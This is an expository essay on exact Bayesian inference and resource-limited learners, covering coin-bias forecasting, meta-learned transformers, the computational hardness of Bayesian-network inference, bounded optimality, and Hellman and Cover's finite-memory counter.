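# Limited Learners and Exact Bayesian Inference: When Resource Limits Lead to Simpler, Interpretable Algorithms

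## What exact Bayesian inference asks of a learner

Bayesian inference is a method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. Psychologists use it as a model of ideal learning, and machine-learning researchers compare trained networks against it. They do so largely because of a theorem that once the assumptions about where the data come from are fixed, no other forecasting method does better on average. But an exact Bayesian learner has to weigh every hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out, and many problems have far too many hypotheses for any brain or computer to do this. A learner short of time or memory will then compute something else, and one argument holds that this substitute tends to be simple, perhaps simple enough to write down in a few lines. To judge that argument, we need to know what the exact computation is, how much a learner loses by departing from it, and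 what people mean when they say that a network or a brain performs it.

### One coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias θ, its probability of landing heads. Someone flips it ten times and gets seven heads. How likely is heads on the eleventh flip?

The Bayesian answer starts from a prior, the probabilities that the learner gives to the possible biases before any flip. Take a uniform prior, under which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the observed flips for each possible bias, here θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to 1:

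p(θ | flips) = p(flips | θ) × p(θ) / p(flips)

The result is the posterior, the probabilities that the learner should hold after seeing the evidence. Here it is a Beta(8, 4) distribution over the possible biases, with a single peak at 0.7. Its two parameters are the number of heads plus one and the number of tails plus one.

To forecast the next flip, the learner averages the probability of heads under every possible bias, weighting each bias by its posterior probability. This average is called the posterior predictive probability. Since a coin of bias θ lands heads with probability θ, the average equals the posterior mean, which here is 8/12, or about 0.667. The general formula is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century.

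If the learner had instead known beforehand that the bias was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, the same ten flips would favour 0.8 by 256 to 1, and the forecast would be 0.798. A Bayesian answer therefore always depends on the prior, which may not match the distribution the coins come from.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast assigned to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a forecast gives heads a probability of 0.667, the loss is 0.405 nats when the coin lands heads and 1.099 nats when it lands tails. The average loss is 0.6365 nats if the true chance of heads is also 0.667.

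Now take a forecaster who skips the prior and uses the raw frequency, 0.7. Its expected loss is 0.6391 nats. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

(2/3) ln(0.667/0.7) + (1/3) ln(0.333/0.3) ≈ 0.0026 nats

The gap between the two forecasters is 0.4 per cent of the loss, so a forecaster can look almost optimal without doing exact Bayesian inference. An experimenter would need to score both on about 3,000 new coins, each with the same record of seven heads in ten, before the gap was two standard errors from zero.

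The raw frequency can also look almost optimal on the wrong test. Excess loss should be averaged over all the records a learner might face, and by that measure the raw frequency's excess loss is infinite. Under the uniform prior, ten flips all come up heads one time in eleven. The raw frequency then gives tails a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if tails comes up next. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts before dividing fixes this. Averaged over all eleven possible counts, the loss from that rule is only 0.0035 nats per forecast higher than the loss from the exact answer.

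The general relation holds for any predictor and any task of this kind. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, write it as an identity:

expected log loss of a predictor = expected log loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor + expected divergence of the predictor from the Bayesian forecast

Given a record of flips, the next flip follows the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over the coins that could have produced the record, weighted by the posterior. The expected loss of any forecast is the unavoidable uncertainty of that distribution plus the forecast's divergence from it. Averaging over records proves the identity. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the forecast matches the posterior predictive, so the posterior predictive is the unique best forecast. John Aitchison proved this optimality in 1975.

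Squared error has a similar split. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) divides the total risk into the gap between the model and the Bayesian estimate, and the posterior variance, which no model can reduce. When the target is the coin's bias, the posterior variance is 0.0171 and the gap for an estimate of 0.7 is 0.0011. The gap adds 6.5 per cent to the minimum risk, compared with 0.4 per cent for log loss on the next flip. The log-loss figure is smaller because the flip is itself random, which raises the minimum loss and makes the error a smaller share of it. Anyone who reports that a learner is "near-optimal" should therefore say what was scored.

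### Why training on many tasks favours the Bayesian answer

A neural network is a large function built from simple units, whose connections have adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss on some examples. Ordinary training uses examples from one task, while meta-learning uses examples from many, and the network has to acquire a procedure for learning new tasks.

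In the coin example, every training sequence comes from a freshly drawn coin, and the network is not given the bias. The next coin will have a different bias, so storing one in the weights is useless, and the weights are better used to store a way of turning flips into forecasts. The training loss is the average log loss over these sequences, which is the left-hand side of the identity. The Bayes-optimal loss on the right-hand side does not depend on the weights, so the only way to lower the training loss is to bring the network's forecasts closer to the Bayesian ones.

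Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) make this argument in general form in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule or a prior into the network; the distribution of training tasks serves as the prior. They also trained a small recurrent network, with 20 memory cells, on coin flips, and it learned to estimate the probability of heads on the next flip, as Laplace's formula does. Language models have a related ability called in-context learning, in which they learn a task from a few examples in the input without any change to their weights. Wakayama and Suzuki analyse this as a case of meta-learning.

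The argument identifies the lowest possible loss but doesn't show that a given network reaches it. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) say that this requires a network that can express the exact forecast for every input and a training procedure that finds the weights to do so. They consider expressiveness a minor worry for wide networks, but they know of no theorem that guarantees training will succeed.

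On easy problems, networks can closely match exact Bayesian inference. Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer (a type of network described below) on coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly drawn biases, then tested both on the first kind of coin. Over 256 forecasts, the first network saved 2.293 bits relative to the second. The saving was 2.290 bits between the exact Bayesian predictors for the same two priors, so the first network had learned the prior as well as the updating.

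The result was less clear-cut on a harder problem, in which 16 symbols stood for hidden pairs of values and the pairing changed with every sequence. Scores are losses in excess of a predictor that knows the true parameters. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor was at 0.038 bits. Two-layer networks only got down to 0.134 and 0.143, close to the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the hidden pairs. Eight-layer networks reached 0.040, but the larger networks also had more training, so depth alone may not explain the improvement.

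### Hidden states and the networks that track them

Unlike a coin's bias, the unknown quantity in many problems changes over time. The standard model for these problems is the hidden Markov model, in which a process moves between hidden states according to fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol at each move. The learner's posterior over the current state is called its belief state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a small example, a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three states, one for each place in the cycle. An observer who starts with no idea of the place gives each a third. Suppose a 1 appears. The process was not about to emit its fixed 0. It emitted either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the former is twice as likely, so the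 observer gives probability 2/3 to "random digit next" and 1/3 to "fixed 0 next". If another 1 follows, only one possibility survives, and the observer knows that the next symbol is 0. In symbols, if η is the row of current probabilities and Tₓ is the table of chances of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief state is

η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

This is Bayes' rule plus a step that updates the probabilities as the process moves to its next state. Different belief states can give the same forecast for the next symbol. After "01", the observer is certain that a random digit comes next. After "10", the next symbol is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The next symbol has a 0.5 chance of being 1 in both cases, but the forecasts for later symbols differ.

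A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a common type. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes all the positions of a sequence in parallel through a stack of layers. At each position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head scores how relevant the other positions are, turns the scores into weights, and returns a weighted average of the information at those positions. In a language model, a head cannot use information from later positions.

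### Three meanings of "performing Bayesian inference"

Saying that a network performs Bayesian inference can mean that its outputs match the Bayesian forecasts, that its internal states encode the posterior, or that it carries out Bayes' rule step by step. Writers switch between these meanings, but evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

Matching outputs is the easiest to test. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained transformers with about 2.7 million weights on problems whose exact answers they could compute. Every sequence used a new problem, so memorising didn't help. On hidden Markov models with five states, the networks' average divergence from the exact answer was about 0.0001 nats. In another task, they revealed a secret one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs one pair at a time, and the divergence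 was 0.0008 nats on inputs the network had not yet seen.

There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such matchings, and Bayes' rule formally requires a posterior over all of them. But the exact prediction for a new input is a uniform distribution over the outputs that have not yet appeared, so a network can compute it by tracking which outputs have been used, without representing any matching. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the network's mapping from inputs to outputs is Bayesian, though they also examine its internals. Psychologists have the same debate about people. In *The Bayesian brain*, Rahnev distinguishes the "as if" view, that behaviour only looks Bayesian, from the "realist" view, that the brain literally holds a prior and a likelihood and combines them. Good performance alone does not show which view is right, because non-Bayesian algorithms can also perform optimally.

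To test the claim about internal states, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a three-state process whose belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream to the exact belief state, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. The fractal vanished when they shuffled which belief state went with which input. They also tested a second process, in which many belief states give the same next-symbol forecast, this time using the residual stream of all layers together. Distances between the network's internal representations followed distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol forecasts much less (R² = 0.31), which shows that the network kept information that was not needed to predict the next symbol.

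A powerful enough decoder can recover the posterior even from a network that merely copies its inputs, because the inputs contain everything needed to work it out. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this the readout fallacy and require that the representation also discard whatever the posterior does not depend on. They tested networks that combined noisy cues or tracked a drifting quantity. The networks' estimates were good, but their internal states kept far too much detail about the inputs, even when the recurrent network had only five units. This objection applies less to Shai and colleagues because their decoder was linear, and a linear map cannot in general do the multiplying and rescaling that belief updating requires. Still, a linear fit shows only that the belief state can be decoded, and the rest of the network may or may not use it.

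*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) illustrates that last gap with two systems that hold the same posterior about a hidden switch, update it identically and report it identically when asked. Both must also classify a digit and flip it if the switch is on. One system uses its posterior to decide whether to flip the digit, and is always right once it has seen the evidence. The other always returns the digit unchanged, so it is wrong whenever the switch is on.

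The claim that a network carries out Bayes' rule step by step is the hardest to make precise, since the rule can take unfamiliar forms. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant show in *Bayesian models and neural networks* that a single-layer network can compute an exact posterior for sorting objects into two classes, provided the features are independent within each class. Its weights are differences of log-likelihood ratios, which it adds up and converts into a probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the network carries out every step of Bayes' rule even though nothing in it looks like the rule.

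A fair test therefore has to compare intermediate states, whatever form they take. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, used a definition of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns each state of the second into a state of the first, so that the states still correspond after every input and the outputs are the same. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, trained another network to learn the translations, and found that the LSTMs and the exact Bayesian solutions could approximately simulate each other. However, one of their measures is weak evidence because the translated states often fitted untrained networks about as well as trained ones, perhaps because even a random recurrent network retains some information about its past inputs.

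Mikulik and colleagues chose prediction tasks for their LSTMs whose exact solution needs only a few running numbers. For a coin, these are the counts of heads and tails. A network that keeps these two counts and applies Laplace's formula is doing exact Bayesian inference with an algorithm that fits on one line. Exact inference and a simple algorithm differ only when the evidence has no such short summary, or when the learner lacks the resources to compute with it.

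## Which limits rule exact inference out, and when

A learner can be short of time, memory, sequential steps, numerical precision, or room to store its own program, and each limit rules out something different. The strongest theorems concern time, and most of them are about Bayesian networks, which compactly represent a probability distribution over many variables.

### Time

In a Bayesian network, every variable is a node in a graph. Arrows run to it from other variables, its parents, and a table gives its probabilities for each combination of the parents' values. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

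Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Pr(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × Pr(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each take no more than 120 numbers to describe, whereas a full list of their joint probabilities has about a billion entries. Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. The obvious method adds up the relevant entries of the full list, which doubles with every extra variable.

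Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions they can check. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but the question was still open in November 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*, 2026).

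The proof works because a Bayesian network can encode a logical formula, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. The satisfiability problem asks whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true, and it is one of the hardest problems in NP. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, uses the formula ¬(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ ¬x₃, "neither x₁ nor x₂, and not x₃". Each x becomes a node that is true with probability one half. Each logical connective becomes a node whose table is its truth table, so that its entries are all zeros and ones. The top node is then true exactly when the formula is, and

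Pr(top node is true) = number of satisfying assignments / 2ⁿ

Here only one of the eight assignments works, the one with all three variables false, so the probability is 1/8. Anyone who can tell whether this probability is zero can solve the satisfiability problem. Computing it exactly means counting the solutions, which complexity theorists believe is even harder.

### Approximate answers

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard for any guaranteed error below one half. An error of at most one half is trivial to guarantee, since the answer 0.5 is always that close to the true probability.

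A fast program that could estimate any conditional probability even crudely, to within 0.49, could also quickly determine whether a formula has a solution. With the formula encoded as before, the program estimates the probability that x₁ is true, given that the top node is true. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the real probability is above zero, so a satisfiable formula must have a solution with x₁ true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below one, so a satisfiable formula must have a solution with x₁ false. The program fixes x₁ to that value and repeats the process for the other variables. After n rounds it has a complete assignment, which is easy to check. If the assignment fails, the formula has no solution. According to Kwisthout, the hardness proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per node.

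Randomness does not help in general. Huggins notes that a fast randomised algorithm with such a guarantee would imply fast randomised algorithms for all of NP. The difficulty comes from the evidence. Without evidence, a learner can run the network forwards, drawing each variable from its table, and count how often an event occurs. About 10,000 runs are enough to estimate the event's probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however large the network. With evidence, the simplest method discards every run that contradicts it, so if the evidence had a prior probability of one in a billion, the learner keeps only about one run in a billion.

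Cognitive scientists have often answered the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable by saying that the brain approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, argue that this answer is incomplete. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the most probable assignment of true or false to a set of hypotheses, given the observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding an assignment whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, for any threshold between 0 and 1.

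They accept that brains probably use quick and inexact methods, and that approximation algorithms often run fast in practice. But those algorithms do well only on some inputs, while the theory they are meant to make tractable covers all inputs. Tractability then comes from restricting the inputs, so a modeller should state the restriction and prove that it is enough to make the problem tractable.

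### Choosing an action

A learner often needs only a good decision, which might be easier to compute than a probability. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies this case. The possible states of the world, their prior probabilities, the available actions and the payoffs are fixed. The decision maker receives a signal and a full description of the process that generated it, in the form of a circuit that takes the state and some random bits and outputs the signal. A drug regulator is in roughly this position, because it knows how a trial works but has no table of how likely each result is for a safe or an unsafe drug.

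Liu's main theorem is that a polynomial-time method can choose the Bayes-optimal action for every such circuit and every signal if and only if one action is best in every state, which makes the signal irrelevant. The theorem assumes that P differs from PP, a class whose standard problem is to decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

If no action is best under every belief, the best action switches at some belief. Liu constructs a circuit with only two possible signals. After one of them, the posterior lies on a line through this switching point, and its position depends on the fraction of assignments that satisfy a given formula. The posterior crosses the switching point when that fraction is one half, so the correct action reveals whether a majority of assignments satisfy the formula. With 50 variables, the fraction changes in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵.

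Near the switching point, the two actions are almost equally good, so a mistake barely lowers the payoff. The theorem on its own therefore shows only that always choosing the better action is hard. Liu's second theorem covers mistakes that lower the payoff a lot. Suppose there are two equally likely states and two actions, and the right action has a payoff of 10 while the wrong one has a payoff of 1. Always choosing the same action guarantees 10 per cent of the best available payoff after every signal. If P differs from NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 10 per cent, even with two signals.

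Judging the method by its average payoff helps only partly. In the same example, ignoring the signal earns an average of 5.5 out of a possible 10. Under a stronger assumption, which some cryptography also relies on, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 55 per cent of the Bayes-optimal average for every circuit. The proof uses circuits with exponentially many possible signals. When the number of signals is known to be modest, the decision maker can run the circuit many times in each state, tabulate the signals and act on the table. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of signals. With high probability, these choices earn any desired share of the optimal average below 100 per cent.

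### Memory

Even when each update is fast, the learner has to store the result. For a coin with a uniform prior over its bias, n flips can produce n + 1 different numbers of heads, and Laplace's formula gives each its own forecast. A learner that can read n off a clock still needs at least log₂(n + 1) bits to tell them apart, which is about 10 bits for a thousand flips and 20 for a million. Without a clock, it must store the counts of both heads and tails, which takes about 19 bits for a thousand flips and 39 for a million.

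The memory needed to store both counts grows without limit, so any fixed memory eventually fails. Eight bits give 256 distinguishable states. There are 253 possible pairs of counts for up to 21 flips and 276 for up to 22, so an eight-bit memory can hold both counts only through the twenty-first flip. After that, some different records must share a state, and designing the best machine under that constraint is a separate problem.

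Logarithmic growth is slow, though, and a million flips need only 39 bits. Memory becomes a serious obstacle when the evidence has no short summary. In the 1930s Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman showed that, under some regularity conditions, only exponential families of distributions have a summary whose number of entries stays fixed as data accumulate. These families include the distributions for coin flips and bell-curve measurements, but not the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with much heavier tails. A learner estimating the centre of a Cauchy distribution must in general keep every measurement.

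If the evidence fits in its input window, a transformer can attend to all of it, so it needs to summarise less than a recurrent network does.

### Depth

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence for each new symbol. Belief updating in a hidden Markov model is recursive, so the belief after the hundredth symbol depends on the belief after the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the start. A recurrent network performs one update per symbol, but a transformer with eight layers has too few to perform a hundred updates in a row.

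Exact inference may not need one sequential step per symbol. A machine can leave the rescaling until the end, so that the rest is a chain of multiplications with one table per symbol. The grouping of these multiplications does not affect the result, so the machine can multiply neighbouring tables in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, processing 1,024 symbols in ten rounds instead of 1,024. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the input, so a machine of fixed depth cannot use this method on inputs that are long enough. Some problems need fewer rounds. For a coin, one attention head can average all the past flips at once, and the average together with the number of flips gives Laplace's forecast.

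Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, looked for the effect of a fixed budget per symbol. They built a family of about 12,000 hidden Markov models from shared parts, trained transformers of four sizes on sequences of 200 symbols, and measured how far the transformers' forecasts diverged from the exact Bayesian forecast at each position. The forecasts matched at the very start. The divergence rose over the next few symbols, while many of the 12,000 models were still plausible, and fell as the evidence narrowed them down. The rise appeared at every size but was smaller in larger networks. Training with more emphasis on short sequences made no significant difference.

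An ordinary computer can calculate the exact forecast here by updating a belief state for each of the 12,000 models, so NP-hardness cannot be the explanation. Gagnon and colleagues blame the transformers' fixed amount of computation per symbol. As evidence, they gave the transformers an extra module that sampled plausible tasks and averaged the resulting forecasts. The module improved the forecasts of the smallest network, which had 1.1 million weights, and more samples improved them further, but it made the largest network's forecasts worse. A shortage of computation could reasonably explain these results, but they do not distinguish too few layers from too little width or imperfect training.

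### Precision and description length

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, which rules out particular ways of doing a Bayesian calculation more often than it puts the answer out of reach. The probability of a particular sequence of fair coin flips halves with each flip, and after about 1,075 flips it is so small that the standard 64-bit format rounds it to zero. Programmers avoid this by storing logarithms or rescaling at every step. Counts can also fail. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so a count that increases by one at a time stops growing at 256. A network can avoid this too, for example by spreading the count over several numbers.

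Description length is the number of bits needed to write the learner down, including its prior. A uniform prior over a coin's bias takes almost none. A prior over a thousand arbitrary coins, with each bias recorded to 20 bits, can take nearly 20,000 bits before compression, and a learner without that much room has to use a simpler prior. But a short program may be very slow, such as the one-line instruction "add up every relevant entry of the joint distribution", which describes exact inference in any Bayesian network. *Algorithms for Bayesian belief network precomputation* discusses the opposite approach of storing answers in advance, which could save time when a few patterns of evidence account for most cases. A learner short of time but with plenty of storage may therefore end up with a large table, which is fast but not simple.

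### Where exact inference is cheap

A conjugate prior is one whose posterior has the same mathematical form, so updating only changes a few parameters. For the coin, updating on a flip only requires adding 1 to one of the Beta distribution's two parameters. If measurements follow a bell curve with known noise, and the prior over their mean is also a bell curve, the learner needs only the number of measurements and their sum to compute the posterior.

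For Bayesian networks, the important property is treewidth, which measures how tangled the graph is. Its definition first links all the parents of each variable to one another and ignores the direction of the arrows. It then groups the variables into overlapping clusters arranged as a tree, so that every link lies inside some cluster and the clusters containing any given variable are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster, in the arrangement that makes that cluster as small as possible. The standard exact algorithm passes tables of probabilities between neighbouring clusters, and its running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the size of the network. With yes-or-no variables, a treewidth of 3 means tables of at most 16 entries, even in a network of a million variables, while a treewidth of 40 means a table of about two trillion.

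Giving each variable few parents does not guarantee a low treewidth, though network designers often do this to try to keep it down. In a 40-by-40 grid with arrows pointing right and down, no variable has more than two parents, yet the treewidth is at least 40.

Exact inference is fast when treewidth is small. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, argued that small treewidth is also necessary, because no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving 3SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models proved the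 hypothesis false in October 2026, so the 2010 proof no longer supports its conclusion.

The refutation changes little else here. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it does not make P equal to NP, so the results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby still stand. It also does not make hard problems easy in practice. Anthropic's models refuted the hypothesis independently, and *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that their algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

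Approximate inference also has easy cases. The encoding of a logical formula depends on probability tables of zeros and ones, but Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that a randomised algorithm can approximate the posterior efficiently if no variable's probabilities vary too much with the values of its parents. Kwisthout adds that the number of observed variables must also be small. Huggins concludes that near-deterministic relationships make inference hard, and that a little real randomness can make it tractable. Limiting how much the probabilities vary does not make exact inference easy.

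Finally, exact inference on small problems takes little computation, whatever their structure. Twenty yes-or-no unknowns have about a million combinations, and a laptop can go through all of them in well under a second.

### Worst cases and the cases a learner meets

Proving that a problem is NP-hard only requires showing that some of its inputs encode difficult formulas, so the proof doesn't establish how often such inputs occur. Cooper's result covers arbitrary networks with any subset of the variables observed, and *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that it does not hold for certain classes of network. Liu similarly qualifies the signal-processing theorems, since particular circuits may have structure that makes the Bayesian choice easy.

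These theorems also don't apply directly to a trained network, because they treat the description of the model as part of the input and let it grow without limit. A network trained on a single hidden Markov model always does inference in that same model. If the model has five hidden states, each update takes 25 multiplications and some rescaling, however long the sequence is. But inference can be hard even when the model is fixed. For example, the observed variables in a large Bayesian network could encode which formula to solve, and the difficulty would then come from the evidence alone.

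Exact inference can also be infeasible in typical cases. Suppose a generator stretches a random, secret 128-bit key into a long stream of bits. An exact Bayesian learner given the generator's design starts with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. After a few hundred bits, almost certainly only one key still fits, and the learner then predicts every later bit with certainty. If the generator is secure, no program that runs in a feasible time can do noticeably better than guessing, so for practically every key even the best such program loses almost one bit more per symbol than the exact learner. The time limit can't cause a larger excess loss than one bit per symbol, because a learner can always forecast a probability of one half.

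A limited learner can still be exactly Bayesian, because a limit matters only if the exact answer, on the tasks and input lengths in question, requires more than the learner has. Whether it does can depend on the prior. If the prior over the coin's bias is uniform, the learner must track the counts of both heads and tails, and an eight-bit memory can no longer do this at the twenty-second flip. If the bias is instead known to be either 0.2 or 0.8, the learner needs only the difference between heads and tails, because each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four. Eight bits can hold any difference from −127 to 127. By the time the difference reaches 127, typically after about 210 flips, the odds are roughly 10⁷⁶ to 1, so the memory can stop counting upwards there and its forecasts will remain practically indistinguishable from the exact ones.

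## The argument from limited capacity to simple algorithms

A learner that cannot afford exact inference still has to forecast and decide by some means. The argument that it will use a simple algorithm has four premises:

1. Exact inference costs more than the learner has.
2. Training, evolution or practice selects whatever performs best within the learner's limits.
3. The best affordable computation is a structured procedure of its own, not Bayesian inference with noise added.
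4. Someone can write that procedure down as a simple algorithm.

Exact inference is out of reach for some combinations of learner and task but takes little computation for others, so the premise that a learner can't do it needs checking case by case. Even where that premise holds, the rest of the argument can fail. Evolution could produce a mediocre procedure instead of the best one available. The best procedure could be the Bayesian one with some random error, in which case "roughly Bayesian" would describe the learner better than any new algorithm. Or the procedure could have plenty of structure and still take a thousand pages to write down.

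### The best program for a given machine

The standard decision maker of economic theory has no such limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes an imaginary agent with complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve the resulting optimisation problem. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, objected in the 1950s that real people have little time and limited powers of thought, so their strategies have to suit their minds as well as their surroundings. His best-known example is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to win at least $5 and is choosing among seven gambles can take the second without looking at the rest if it always pays at least $5.50. In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak asked how much reasoning an agent must manage to count as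 rational at all.

Neither proposal picks out the right procedure for a given agent. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, supplied a criterion that does. They consider a program l that runs on a machine M in a set of environments E, and write V for the average value of what happens as a result. A program is bounded-optimal if it does as well as any other program that the machine can run:

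l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

The maximum is over programs, not actions, because time passes while a program computes. A chess program that searches for the perfect move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find it.

The main example is a machine that sorts mail and must finish with each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading addresses, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average if they finish. If the next letter always arrives after six seconds, the best program runs the five-second procedure. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first ten seconds, the five-second procedure earns an average of 0.25 and the seven-second procedure only 0.21, because it more often runs out of time. Running the two-second procedure first and then the five-second one also earns 0.25. The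 best program therefore depends on the deadline, and more than one program can be best.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adapted this criterion to people. Time and attention spent on one decision are unavailable for later ones, so they put a price on thinking. They look for the best heuristic, a rule that ignores part of the relevant information or combines it in a simpler way than Bayes' rule requires. The resource-rational heuristic for a brain B is

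h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }, over all heuristics h that B can execute

Here u(result) is the value of the judgement or decision that the heuristic produces. The cost depends on how long the heuristic runs, which mental resources it uses, and how valuable those resources would be for other tasks.

Because the criterion subtracts a penalty for mental effort, Lieder and Griffiths expect it to "almost invariably favor a simple heuristic" over working out the optimum in one's head. The formula alone does not imply this, because it favors exact inference if the brain can carry out Bayes' rule and the penalty for doing so is small enough. To see whether the best procedure within a learner's limits is simple, it helps to have a problem for which mathematicians know that procedure.

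### Guessing a coin's bias with five memory states

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, asked how well a learner can tell two hypotheses apart if its memory has only m possible states. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.6 or 0.4, and both are equally likely. After each flip, the learner moves to another state or stays where it is, then guesses the coin's bias from its current state alone. It has no clock, and its rules never change. The aim is to guess wrong as rarely as possible in the long run.

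For an exact Bayesian learner, the chance of error shrinks to zero. As with the coin of bias 0.2 or 0.8, the learner needs only the number of heads minus the number of tails, but a fixed memory cannot hold a difference that grows without limit. Hellman and Cover proved a formula for the lowest error that m states allow, which for equal priors reduces to

1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

The quantity γ measures how strongly single observations can separate the hypotheses. For this coin it is (0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6) = 2.25. The lowest possible error is therefore 0.40 with two states, 0.31 with three and 0.165 with five.

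Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) outline the proof in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*. The strength of the evidence that a state carries is the fraction of time the machine spends there when the bias is 0.6, divided by the fraction when the bias is 0.4. When the states are ranked by this ratio, neighbours differ by a factor of at most γ, which is 2.25 here. With five states, the highest ratio is therefore at most 2.25⁴, or about 25.6, times the lowest. Splitting this factor evenly gives odds of about 5.06 to 1 in favour of 0.6 at one end and 5.06 to 1 against it at the other. A guess at those odds is wrong one time in 6.06, which is the 0.165 in the formula.

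To get close to this error, a machine has to spend nearly all its time in its two end states, where the evidence is strongest. The obvious machine is a counter from 1 to 5 that goes up on heads, down on tails, and stays put when it can go no further. It is in an end state only 46 per cent of the time, and its long-run error is 0.275.

Hellman and Cover's improvement is to make the end states hard to leave. At 1 or 5, the counter ignores most of the flips that would move it inwards and acts on a small random fraction of them. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, give the full recipe for this "saturable counter". From its rules one can work out the error for any choice of the fraction:

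| Fraction of inward flips acted on at the ends | Long-run error with five states |
|---|---|
| 1 (the plain counter) | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.186 |
| 0.01 | 0.167 |
| approaching 0 | approaches 0.165 |
| exactly 0, starting in the middle | 0.308 |

A counter that never leaves its end states stays in whichever one it reaches first, and it does no better than the best three-state machine. The error falls as the fraction shrinks but jumps when the fraction reaches zero, so machines can come arbitrarily close to the bound, but none is best. Getting closer to the bound makes the counter slower. With a fraction of 0.01, a counter that has settled at the wrong end takes about 400 flips on average to reach the right one.

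The whole procedure fits in three lines:

- Start at 3. Add one for heads and subtract one for tails, staying between 1 and 5.
- At 1 or 5, ignore a random 99 per cent of the flips that would lead inwards.
- Guess 0.6 above 3 and 0.4 below it. At 3, guess either.

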